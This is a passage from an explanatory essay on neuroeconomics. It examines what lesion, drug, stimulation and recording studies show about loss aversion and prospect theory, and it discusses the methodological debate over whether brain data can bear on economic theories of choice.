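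Similar oppositions appear in rats. *Opposing, multiplexed information in lateral and ventral orbitofrontal cortex* reports that one part of OFC represented the value of a reward and a neighbouring part the downside of waiting for it, and that the balance between them varied with the rats' decisions to stay or leave. In other human recordings, regions changed together instead. *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* describes 20 epilepsy patients who played a game based on Pac-Man, collecting rewards while a ghost might attack. Slow theta rhythms in the hippocampus, amygdala, OFC and anterior cingulate cortex all grew stronger during approach and weakened during avoidance.

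Vanderbilt University's *Reward circuit local field potential modulations precede risk taking* (2025) found that a signal in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) predicted high bets in risky situations. In Starkweather's game, by contrast, the more lateral site became active before people avoided a risk. The two studies used different tasks and may have measured different rhythms at different spots. With so few patients, it is too early to conclude that one part of the OFC is responsible for approach and another for avoidance.

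## What lesions, drugs and stimulation show about cause

When the amygdala responds to a possible loss, it is tempting to conclude that the person felt afraid. Psychologists call this step reverse inference, because it runs backwards from activity in a brain region to a mental process. In 2006 Russell Poldrack, a co-author of the 2007 study of loss aversion by Tom and colleagues, used Bayes' rule to show how much such an inference is worth:

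P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) / P(active)

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and in 50% of tasks that do not. A researcher who puts the probability of fear at 50% before the scan should raise it only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%, if the region is active. If the region were active in only 10% of the tasks without fear, the probability would rise to 89%. With the first set of figures, finding the region inactive lowers the probability to 29%, as long as the scanner would have detected a response.

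### Prediction and cause

A region's activity may predict a choice without helping to produce it. For example, one region might compare two gambles, send the result to the areas that control the hand, and send a copy to a second region that stores it for later learning. A researcher could decode the choice equally well from either region, but damage to the second would not change the choice. The opposed signals in the orbitofrontal cortex that predicted whether players would enter a hallway could be such copies. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the players chose differently.

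Even then, a change in choices does not show which term of prospect theory has changed. Suppose a person accepts gambles by the rule used earlier, P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·G − c·L)), with b = 0.2, λ = 2 and a = 0 (no general leaning for or against gambling). The table shows how often this person accepts three even-chance gambles, and how often they would do so under each of three possible effects of a lesion or drug.

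| | Win $20 or lose $15 | Win $40 or lose $10 | Win $20 or nothing, instead of a sure $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12% | 98% | 50% |
| λ falls to 1 | 73% | Over 99% | 50% |
| General caution falls (a rises to 3) | 73% | Over 99% | 95% |
| Choices become noisier (b and c fall to a quarter) | 38% | 73% | 50% |

An experimenter who offered only the first gamble could mistake any of these changes for a fall in loss aversion. Gambles without losses reveal a change in general caution, and very attractive gambles reveal noise. Inattention would also look like noise, since a distracted person's answers depend less on the amounts.

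### Patients with damage to the amygdala or vmPFC

In 2010 Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs reported on two patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that had damaged the amygdala on both sides of their brains. According to Caltech, where Camerer and Adolphs worked, both patients took risky gambles much more often than people of the same age and education, and showed no aversion to losing money. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2018) gives a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.52 to 1.76 for the comparison participants. De Martino and colleagues also reported that the patients responded normally to changes in a gamble's expected value and risk, so more random choices are unlikely to explain their behavior.

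Caution is harder to rule out. Camerer told Caltech that the amygdala triggers "a sense of caution toward making gambles in which you might lose". That could be a fixed reluctance set off by any possible loss, whereas λ multiplies the loss and so matters more as the loss grows. The other difficulty is that there were only two patients. The less loss-averse half of Nie and colleagues' participants had an average λ of 0.96, so a λ near 1 is not rare in healthy people. If a quarter of healthy people have a λ of 1 or less, two people picked at random would both be in that group about 1 time in 16.

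As a partial check, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two other patients with the same disease, 34-year-old twin sisters, on the framing task, which describes the sure amount as money kept or money lost. If the amygdala activity that earlier scans found in this task caused the framing effect, the twins should not have shown it. But they gambled 15% and 18% more often under the loss wording, compared with 23% for 20 healthy women, a difference well within the normal range.

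This does not contradict the 2010 result. In the framing task, λ does not affect which option has the higher value. A person who had lost only loss aversion should therefore show a normal framing effect and gamble as often as other people under each wording. The twins seemed to gamble more under both. Talmi and colleagues estimate that 92% to 94% of healthy people would gamble less than the twins did, but the difference was not significant (one-tailed p values of 0.06 to 0.08). If the difference is real, the damage reduced a caution more general than loss aversion.

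Results from other patients also fit the idea of general caution better than a change in λ. Talmi and colleagues describe a study by Weller and colleagues in which people with damage to the front of the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, gambled more than others when choosing between gains but not when choosing between losses. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* compared twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, apparently the same sisters, with 17 healthy women and found that the twins behaved less anxiously in a game that set rewards against a threat. But *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* attributes the change in approach decisions to the neighbouring hippocampus, not the amygdala. In that study, three patients were less deterred than ten healthy people as the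 potential loss grew.

Brains also adapt to damage. Urbach-Wiethe disease is congenital, so other regions may have taken over some of the amygdala's work in these patients. Monkeys that lose the amygdala in infancy, for example, show more fear in social situations, while monkeys that lose it as adults do not. The twins' intact framing effect is therefore weak evidence that the amygdala plays no part in framing in other people. Conversely, the 2010 patients may value gambles differently because they have spent decades learning less from bad outcomes, even if the amygdala does nothing at the moment of choice. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood would avoid this problem, but their injuries usually extend into other regions.

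Damage to the vmPFC has a different effect. Fellows and Farah (2007) asked people simple preference questions, such as which of two foods they liked better, and found that patients with vmPFC damage contradicted themselves more often than others, for instance preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Camille and colleagues (2011) found that such patients were also less consistent when choosing between bundles of goods. Both results suggest that people need this region to choose consistently, which fits its role in valuation. They are little evidence for or against prospect theory, since none of these choices involved risk. The damage would belong in the noise row of the table above, where the patient accepts an unattractive toss more than three times as often although λ is still 2.

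### Propranolol and loss aversion

Drugs allow researchers to compare the same person with and without a treatment, and to test many more people than they could by studying a rare disease. Propranolol, a common treatment for high blood pressure, blocks some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline, chemical messengers that make the heart race. In *Determinants of Propranolol's Selective Effect on Loss Aversion*, Sokol-Hessner, Lackovic and colleagues (2015) gave 47 people the drug on one occasion and a placebo on another. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers estimated loss aversion, risk attitude and choice consistency separately, and found that propranolol reduced only loss aversion. The size of the reduction depended on a person's initial loss aversion (λ) and body mass index, which the researchers used to account for differences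 in effective dose.

Of all the drug studies here, this one comes closest to showing a change in a single term of prospect theory. The separate estimates make noise or a general change in risk-taking less likely explanations. The dependence on initial λ is less convincing, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. With the reliability of 0.68 that Mkrtchian and colleagues found, people who score 1 point above the average λ in one session will, on average, score only 0.68 above it in the next, even without a drug. If the initial λ came from one of the two sessions being compared, an ineffective drug would still seem to reduce loss aversion in the most loss-averse people. The link with body mass is harder to explain this way.

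Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge built on the result with a theory that the amygdala uses noradrenaline to influence how the striatum responds to possible losses, while dopamine carries information about rewards to the striatum. They predicted that more noradrenaline would make people avoid losses more. So far the evidence is against this prediction. Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2024), in *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that drugs which stimulate the noradrenaline system did not change loss aversion. They call the effect of blocking the system on sensitivity to losses "tentative". Perhaps the system's activity can be lowered more than it can be raised, but the theory did not predict that.

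Propranolol also affects more than losses:

- In a task described in *Neurophysiological contributors to advantageous risk-taking*, people pumped up balloons that earned more with each pump but could burst. Those on propranolol made about as many pumps overall, but late in the task they made fewer on the balloons that lasted longest. Weaker loss aversion should have led to more pumps.
- *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control* reports that the drug changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task, although it did not affect the accuracy itself. It also made them rely more on planning when they learned from rewards.

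The balloon task required learning, so the drug may have affected learning instead of the attitude to loss. A pill reaches the whole body, and a fall in the fitted loss-aversion parameter λ does not show that the drug acted on a region or process devoted to losses.

### Dopamine and serotonin

L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, has a different effect from propranolol. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge describe a 2015 experiment in which 30 people took L-DOPA before choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Some gambles offered only a possible gain, some only a possible loss, and some either a gain or a loss, always with even chances. The drug increased gambling only when there was nothing to lose, and loss aversion (λ) did not change. A general fall in caution would have led people to take more of the mixed gambles too.

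The best-fitting model had an extra parameter for gain-only gambles that prospect theory lacks, a constant pull towards gambling regardless of the amounts. A flatter or straighter value function would be a poor substitute, because its effect would grow with the stakes. The researchers interpreted the pull as an automatic tendency to approach rewards. However, *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* reproduces the same results with a computer model in which dopamine shifts the balance between two opposed pathways in the striatum, so the experiment does not settle what the pull is.

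Studies of other groups give some support to the separation between dopamine and loss aversion. *The Cognitive Cost of Motor Control*, a review of research on Parkinson's disease, describes a study in which dopamine medication produced a similar tendency to gamble in 22 patients with no history of depression. In another 21 patients with such a history, however, the drug's effect on loss aversion was related to the severity of their depression. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* found no significant effect on λ for L-DOPA (p = 0.157) or for citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels (p = 0.295). Each comparison involved about 87 people. If the two groups were equal in size, a comparison would have a good chance of detecting only a fairly large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations, so a small effect of dopamine on λ remains possible.

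Veeva's *Molecular basis of loss aversion* describes a planned trial that would test L-DOPA and propranolol against a placebo in about 60 healthy people. Testing both drugs in one experiment would be useful because the existing comparison relies on separate studies with different gambles.

Macoveanu, Rowe and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin 2A receptors contribute to the regulation of risk-averse decisions*, studied one type of serotonin receptor. Their 20 participants saw seven cards face down in two sets and bet on which set contained the ace of hearts. A set of six cards was likely to win a small prize, and a single card was unlikely to win a large one. The prizes gave both sets the same expected value. After a dose of ketanserin, which blocks the receptor, participants chose the larger set more often than in a session without a drug (F = 5.3, p < 0.05).

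Macoveanu and colleagues suggest that ketanserin changed the decision weights for small probabilities, large ones or both. At least two other terms of prospect theory could produce the same shift in choices. If the unlikely prize is six times as large as the likely one, a value function with the standard exponent of 0.88 makes it worth only 4.8 times as much, and a lower exponent would make it even less attractive. Greater loss aversion (a higher λ) would also favour the larger set of cards, since the chance of losing the bet is 1 in 7 with six cards and 6 in 7 with one. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to vary the prizes, losses and probabilities independently.

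The study also had no placebo session, and participants could tell that they were receiving an infusion. The effect remained when the researchers compared ketanserin with an infusion of citalopram (F = 10.0, p = 0.005), so expectation or discomfort is a less likely cause. In the same people, neither citalopram nor a diet that lowers serotonin changed risk-taking. If serotonin does regulate caution, its effects may depend on the receptor, and drugs that raise or lower serotonin everywhere could cancel them out.

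### Electrical stimulation

Stimulation is more local than a drug and, unlike a lesion, reversible. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a weak current passes between electrodes on the scalp. Researchers generally expect it to make the brain area under the positive electrode (the anode) more excitable and the area under the negative electrode (the cathode) less so. In *Activation of the DLPFC Reveals an Asymmetric Effect in Risky Decision Making* (2017), Huang, Chen and colleagues stimulated the left or right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 120 students for 15 minutes before they made their choices. Another 30 students received a sham treatment, in which the current stopped after 30 seconds.

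Each student then worked through a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid 12 or 10 yuan and the riskier one 23 or 2 yuan, and the chance of the higher amount rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A second list turned all the amounts into losses. The table gives the average row at which students switched lotteries. A later switch means more caution in the list of gains, but less caution in the list of losses.

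| Group | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | 5.53 | 4.50 |
| Left, anode | 6.60 | 4.77 |
| Left, cathode | 5.97 | 4.77 |
| Right, anode | 5.70 | 5.00 |
| Right, cathode | 5.70 | 5.23 |

Only two groups differed significantly from the sham group. Students with the anode on the left were more cautious with gains (p = 0.019), and those with the cathode on the right took more risks with losses (p = 0.037). Neither list can measure loss aversion, although Huang and colleagues present these results as evidence about its neural basis. The first list contains no losses, and in the second λ multiplies every amount, so it cannot change which lottery is better.

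The lists also cannot distinguish the effect of the value function from that of probability weighting. A person who counts each yuan equally and takes probabilities at face value switches to the riskier lottery at row 5 of the gain list. Someone whose value function has an exponent of 0.5 switches at row 6, and so does someone who counts each yuan equally but weights probabilities with the standard γ of 0.61. The stimulation may have changed either curve, or a general willingness to take risks.

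It is also unclear whether the polarity of the current mattered. All four stimulated groups switched later than the sham group on both lists, although the anode and cathode should have opposite effects. Stimulation of any kind may have delayed switching, or the sham group may have switched unusually early by chance. If the five groups did not truly differ, the sham group would still have the earliest average switch on a given list one time in five.

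The current also spreads, and each electrode covered 35 square centimetres. The second electrode sat over parietal cortex, where the precision of number signals predicts people's attitude to risk and where magnetic stimulation has changed that attitude. Earlier studies of prefrontal stimulation found effects in different directions. Huang and colleagues list one in which people became more cautious with the anode on the right and the cathode on the left, and another in which the same arrangement made people seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses. A third found no change when it enhanced activity on either side. The studies used different tasks, so their results may not contradict each other, but there is no agreed effect for a theory to explain.

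Electrodes inside the brain are far more precise. In 2020 Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported two experiments in which they stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had earlier found cells there whose activity varies with value. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and shifted the animals' choices in a predictable direction. A stronger current made the choices more variable. These experiments provide much better evidence that choices depend on OFC activity than decoding does.

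The shift in one direction is especially informative because general disruption or inattention would mainly add noise, as the stronger current did. But electrical current excites every cell and passing fibre near the electrode, including fibres that connect distant regions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of one type of cell. The monkeys also chose between juices with no chance of loss. The experiment showed that value signals affect choice, which is consistent with both expected utility theory and prospect theory, but it did not test loss aversion or probability weighting.

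### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody knows how the brain makes a choice, so researchers cannot check whether these methods lead to the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

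They began by removing the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for one or two of the games. Each of these performs a small operation, such as part of an addition, that the affected games happened to need while starting, but a simple lesion study would classify some of them as "Donkey Kong transistors". The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game required, but gave a misleading idea of what those transistors do.

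Jonas and Kording then treated each transistor's switching like a neuron's firing. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons seem to respond to value. None of the five they showed had a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which collects results. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

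Some of the results were useful. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of the patterns matched important parts of the chip's operation, namely its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But a researcher who didn't already know how the chip worked could not have identified these parts from the patterns, and none of the methods revealed the basic cycle in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

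One objection to the comparison is that brains, unlike microprocessors, have many types of cell, tolerate the loss of single neurons, and work in parallel. Jonas and Kording accept the differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller, has one type of transistor and never behaves randomly. The tolerance of damage does matter for lesions, however. A neurologist studies the loss of millions of cells, which is more like removing a whole component than a single transistor. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those that have lost only their video output, and finds that they share damage to the video card. She correctly links the card to video output, but this doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

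A second objection is that good experimenters design tasks to isolate one process, whereas starting a video game mixes many operations. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but they doubt that anyone can isolate a process so cleanly in a brain. Experiments on choice can come closer by including gambles both with and without losses and varying each amount separately, as the L-DOPA study did.

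*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites the chip experiment in support of a much larger claim, that lesion studies cannot establish that the mind is identical to the brain. The experiment gives little support to that claim, because everything the chip did depended on its transistors and the program it was running, even though the researchers could not work out the program from the effects of damage and the patterns of activity.

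## Whether brain data can bear on a theory of choice

Jonas and Kording's trouble with the microprocessor was practical, and better instruments might overcome it. Gul and Pesendorfer, two economic theorists at Princeton, raised an objection that better instruments would not remove. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) argued that even a complete account of how the brain chooses could neither support nor refute an economic theory of choice.

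### The case for mindless economics

The argument has three premises:

1. The content of an economic theory is its testable implications, and these are all about choices.
2. The theory makes no claim about how the brain produces those choices.
3. Evidence can support or refute a theory only if the theory makes some claim about the matter in question.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Hardly anyone disputes the premise about evidence. Econlib (2006) gives the extreme case of someone offering a study of cats to disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

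The premise that economic theories imply nothing about the brain depends on what economists mean by their terms. Gul and Pesendorfer treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, so calling someone a utility maximiser means only that their choices are consistent enough for some utility function to reproduce them. Slides titled *the idea of neuroeconomics* make the same point with two statements about risk aversion. In the first, from *Neuroeconomics*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) wrote that immediate fear drives much risk-averse behaviour and that fear seems to originate largely in the amygdala. The second is a textbook definition, which says that a person is risk-averse if their utility curve bends downwards. Brain scans can count against the first statement but not the second, because a person with such a curve could have any pattern of amygdala activity.

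Gul and Pesendorfer defend the premise that only choices matter with a dilemma. Suppose a finding about the brain inspires a new theory. If the theory predicts new choices, economists can test it on choices, and the finding no longer matters. If it doesn't, it adds nothing. They don't object to economists taking inspiration from neuroscience, but they write that a person's degree of risk aversion "cannot be identified through a physiological examination".

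The dilemma leaves out cases in which two theories predict different choices but nobody can collect the choice data needed to tell them apart. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) takes an example from finance. Stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods, either because investors' tolerance for risk changes or because their expectations are mistaken. Prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In a simplified version, a price of $99 could mean that investors expect a payoff of $110 and multiply it by 0.90 for time and risk, or that they expect $100 and multiply it by 0.99. Asking investors what they expect could settle the matter with evidence other than their choices.

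Schipper (2009) argues in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that economists already rely on more than choices. A machine that looks up answers in a list can copy anyone's choices from a finite set of options. Gul and Pesendorfer define a person's welfare by what the person chooses, so they would have to credit the machine with welfare too. Economists avoid this only because they know that the chooser is human, which they could not have learned from any set of choices. This is a good objection to the definition of welfare but a weaker one to the argument about brain data, since the machine and the person would still make the same choices, and a theory that predicted one's choices would predict the other's.

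### Two readings of prospect theory

The attitude behind the argument is older than neuroeconomics. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, though he has probably never seen them. An as-if model succeeds if it predicts the shots.

If prospect theory is read as an as-if model, it is a formula that reproduces choices, and a λ of 2 means only that a person refuses tosses unless the gain is about twice the loss. The mindless argument then applies in full. If Tom and colleagues had found no region in which activity fell more steeply with losses, the formula would have predicted the same choices just as well. By the same argument, the steep slopes they did find are not evidence for the formula, although many papers in this field treat them as if they were.

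Prospect theory can also be read as a claim about psychological processes. Tversky and Kahneman borrowed the idea of diminishing sensitivity from perception, and the framing phase makes little sense except as something people do. On this reading, the premise that the theory makes no claims about such processes is false, and brain data could count for or against it. The evidence would be indirect, because the theory's claims are about framing and valuing, not about cells. Padoa-Schioppa thinks neuroscience always bears on economics in this indirect way, through psychology. He wrote in 2008 that neuroscience can improve theories in psychology and that psychology can improve economic models, but that it was not yet clear whether this would happen.

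A mixture of the two readings is hard to defend. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, complain that behavioural economists claim to be more realistic than their rivals while defending models, including prospect theory, that are "almost surely wrong as descriptions of true psychological processes". A person who followed the 1992 formula would have to rank the outcomes, transform the cumulative probabilities, subtract neighbouring weights and add the products, all within a couple of seconds. If nobody believes people do this, a neural correlate of the result needs some other interpretation.

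As-if models also have a practical weakness, because researchers can't tell from them when they will stop working. Someone relying on Friedman's equations would wrongly expect the player to do as well on a tilted table. A weighting function fitted in one setting can mislead in the same way. Frydman and Jin found that the curve moved when they changed which probabilities people expected. A theory of the process behind the curve predicted this change, but a researcher with only the fitted curve would have had no reason to anticipate it.

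### The case for opening the black box

Camerer and colleagues reject the premise that only choices matter. They say economists adopted as-if models for lack of an alternative. In 1871 William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and feelings that can be inferred only from behaviour don't help predict it. Scanners and electrodes, they argue, have removed this reason for using as-if models. They distinguish an incremental use of neuroscience, which adds variables to existing models or suggests better formulas, from a radical one, which would rebuild economics around automatic and emotional processes.

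This reply to the argument only partly succeeds. New instruments give economists a reason to widen their theories, but they do not turn an existing theory into one about the brain. Later work has also weakened the bolder examples. When 70 teams analysed the same scans of people weighing gains and losses, the combined results supported none of the hypotheses about the amygdala.

Camerer replies more directly in *The case for mindful economics*. He treats the exclusion of brain data as a definition of economics, and "there is no debating a definition", but he disputes Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that their opponents could offer no example of a choice parameter observed through brain imaging. He points to an experiment that he, Ming Hsu and colleagues published in 2005 on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Across the people they scanned, an ambiguity aversion parameter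 estimated from choices was related to activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. Extrapolating this relationship to a person with no activity there gave a value of 0.85. The choices of patients with damage to the region gave 0.82.

The example shows that such an inference is possible, so the denial counts against the claim that nobody had tried one. The close match between the two numbers is less impressive than it looks. An fMRI signal is a difference between conditions, so a signal of zero means that the region responded equally to both, not that the region was absent. The prediction also lies at or beyond the edge of the scanned people's data, where a small error in the slope matters most. And the researchers needed people's choices to find the line.

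Camerer also wants to use brain data to choose between theories that fit the same choices. About a dozen theories explain the basic pattern of ambiguity aversion, and economists could spend years working out what each implies for contracts or share prices. If only some of them are plausible as accounts of the brain, he would take those more seriously. This saves work only when the theories are read as claims about a process, because a theory offered purely as a formula cannot be more or less plausible as biology. Even for process theories, how much brain data help depends on how much the theories differ in the brain activity they predict, and those that Williams and colleagues compared gave almost the same values.

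### Bernheim's middle position

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, puts the dispute into a few symbols. Let x be the conditions that economists normally observe, such as prices and income, and ω everything else that affects a person, including the state of the brain. The choice y is then

y = f(x, ω)

A neuroscientist studies the steps inside f. The conditions x produce neural activity, z = Z(x, ω), which together with the conditions produces the choice, y = Y(z, x, ω). An economist usually wants only the distribution of y for each x, such as how much people buy at each sales tax rate, and treats the rest as noise.

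Bernheim uses this to explain why many economists are unmoved, saying that they do not normally ask about Y and Z. If two neural processes lead to different distributions of choices, economists should be able to see the difference in ordinary data. Otherwise, the distinction between the processes is of no use to them. A full model built up from neurons would need so much detail about each person's brain that most of it would again be treated as noise.

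Loss aversion is an example that supports his view. It would be hard to use a brain scan to tell a person who gives losses twice the weight of equal gains from one who judges each amount by where it falls in the range on offer. An experimenter can tell them apart from their choices alone by offering gains and losses over equal ranges.

Bernheim also disputes an analogy that Camerer and others draw between the brain and the firm. Economists once modelled the firm as a box that turned labour and capital into output, and later opened it to study contracts and incentives. Bernheim answers that people inside a firm trade with one another, and trade was always the subject of economics. He adds that economists never studied the engineering behind production. He also asks whether good economics requires "mastery of string theory", since every box has another inside it.

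Yet Bernheim does not accept that brain data are irrelevant in principle. Ordinary economic data could reveal everything an economist wants if they existed for every condition of interest, but often they do not exist or come from uncontrolled conditions. A government considering a new tax, for example, has no choices made under that tax to examine. His argument is sound and assumes little, but neuroeconomists must still name an economic question that their data would answer better, and he found their proposals up to then too vague to persuade a sceptic.

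### Harrison and Ross on skulls and institutions

Harrison and Ross (2010), in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, argue against the same premise by pointing to what economists already do. Besides using formulas that link incentives to choices, economists routinely fit models with hidden parameters for people's tastes and discount rates, and they include interest rates, which summarise a process involving many other people's decisions. Economists evidently allow processes in their models, so the ban must apply only to processes inside the skull, and Harrison and Ross call such a ban "mere prejudice".

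A defender could reply that an interest rate changes what the chooser can afford, whereas the state of the chooser's brain does not, but this is a reason to include interest rates in the model, not to exclude everything else. Harrison and Ross are right that no general rule follows, since how much of the decision process a model needs depends on the data. On their account, the best models of how people discount future rewards include some parameters for the process, but only as many as researchers can estimate from the choices.

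They are equally critical of most brain scanning research. They divide neuroeconomics into two branches. They defend the one associated with Paul Glimcher, which uses the economic concept of utility to model how neurons assign value. They criticize the other, which repeats well-known demonstrations of irrationality inside a scanner, for weak statistics and for inferring mental processes too readily from active brain regions. Their deeper objection is that its researchers look for rationality in the wrong place. In Gode and Sunder's 1993 computer simulations, traders bid at random, except that none could trade at a loss. These markets were about as efficient as markets with human traders. The rules of the auction produced the efficiency, so a scan of the traders would not have explained it.

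This supports part of Gul and Pesendorfer's position, but for a different reason. Some facts about markets do not depend on how individuals choose, and brain data will not help explain those. That reason does not apply to whether a person accepts a $20/$15 toss, which does depend on how individuals choose.

### Marr's three levels

Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions about the same choice. In a 1982 book, the vision researcher David Marr separated three such questions: what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure.

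Take a person who accepts a coin toss whenever the gain is more than twice the loss. That rule answers the question of what. At least two procedures would produce it. The person could double the loss and subtract it from the gain, accepting if the result is above zero, or divide the gain by the loss, accepting if the result is above 2. The answers are the same for every toss. The quantities computed along the way are not:

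| Toss | Gain minus twice the loss | Gain divided by loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $40 or lose $15 | 10 | 2.67 | Accept |
| Win $20 or lose $5 | 10 | 4 | Accept |
| Win $20 or lose $15 | −10 | 1.33 | Refuse |

If a brain region holds the result of the procedure, it should respond equally to the first two tosses in a person who subtracts and differently in a person who divides. Brain data could then reveal the person's procedure, which error-free choices never would. But real choices contain errors, and a person who divides should accept the second toss more reliably than the first. With enough repetitions, the experimenter could also learn the procedure from those errors or from response times.

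At the hardware level, the question is which neurons represent the amounts and how they combine them. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since a pocket calculator and a brain can each run either procedure. But neurons are noisy and have a limited range of firing rates, so a procedure that needs exact amounts is a poor candidate for the brain.

In these terms, Gul and Pesendorfer confine economics to what people choose. Prospect theory, read as a formula, also describes what people choose, but it lacks Marr's "why" because it doesn't explain what a person gains by weighting a 10% chance at 0.19. Efficient coding offers a reason for such weighting. Wu and Glimcher's literal view, that neurons encode values and the brain selects the highest, is a claim about procedure and hardware, so an experiment can refute it without refuting the formula.

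### What a mechanism would have to contain

Many philosophers of neuroscience think that a formula without a mechanism does not explain anything. David Kaplan and Carl Craver set out a strict version of this view in 2011. They argued that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the system that produces it, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts or activities. By this standard, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because the barometer plays no part in causing the weather.

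For prospect theory to pass this test, something in the brain would have to respond more strongly to losses than to gains, something would have to weight probabilities, and altering either should change choices as altering λ or γ changes the formula's output. Propranolol's effect on loss aversion comes closest to such a result, but it does not identify a part of the brain. Probability weighting may pose a deeper problem, because the summed activity of a few kinds of neuron can follow the human curve even though each kind follows a simpler rule. In a brain like that, the curve would describe the neurons' combined activity, but no single part would correspond to γ.

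A critic can answer that some good explanations leave out a system's parts. Efficient coding, for instance, would explain the shape of the curve in either a brain or a machine. Kaplan and Craver allow a model to omit detail, as long as what remains corresponds to something real. Efficient coding meets that condition only if the brain devotes most of its limited capacity to the probabilities it encounters most often, so brain recordings could contradict this explanation too.

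John Krakauer and colleagues accept that mechanisms matter, but in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) they argued that researchers have to work out what an animal is doing, and by what procedure, before they can tell what a neuron contributes. One of their examples is the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. In a behavioural experiment, patients moved as accurately as healthy people at the same speed but needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. They seemed reluctant to spend the effort rather than unable to move fast without losing accuracy. That result changed what researchers should look for in the dopamine system. Recordings alone would not have suggested this explanation, because the disease damages the same cells in either case.

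The research on loss aversion supports them. If the behavioural work of Walasek and colleagues had come first, the 2007 scanning study could have used both equal and unequal ranges. Behavioural work need not always come first, since a brain recording can also suggest a new experiment on choices, as the MEG study by Nie and colleagues did.

### Forecasting choices from brain data

Arguments about principle would matter less if brain data regularly predicted choices that other data missed. The early results were modest. In 2007 Brian Knutson and colleagues showed 26 people a series of products, then the prices, and let them decide whether to buy. They could predict about 60% of the decisions from activity in the nucleus accumbens, insula and medial prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% by guessing. Camerer cites the study as evidence that brain activity improves on people's stated preferences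 as a predictor of choice, "albeit modestly", while Harrison and Ross cite it as an example of drawing sweeping conclusions from a small sample.

Later studies attempted something bolder, which was to scan a few dozen people and forecast what a much larger public would do.

- Gregory Berns and Sara Moore scanned 27 adolescents as they listened to songs by little-known artists, and checked the sales about three years later. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated with sales at roughly 0.3, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation. The adolescents' own ratings of the songs did not predict sales.
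- Emily Falk and colleagues showed smokers three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex put the campaigns in the same order as the increase in calls, and the smokers' own judgements did not.
- Alexander Genevsky and colleagues scanned 30 people who decided whether to support 36 projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects reached their targets weeks later. The participants' choices did not, and neither did activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, although it had predicted what the participants themselves would choose.

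Simple arithmetic shows how a brain signal could forecast the public's choices better than the scanned students' own choices could. Suppose that a project's appeal to these students has two parts with equal variance, one shared with the public and one peculiar to students. Even if measured perfectly, the students' choices would correlate with the shared part at only 0.71, and scanning more students would not help. Suppose also that the accumbens responds only to the shared part, but with so much noise that the correlation in one person is 0.25. Averaging the activity of 30 people raises the correlation to 0.82. Genevsky and colleagues similarly propose that the accumbens registers an early emotional response that people have in common, while later stages add considerations that differ between them.

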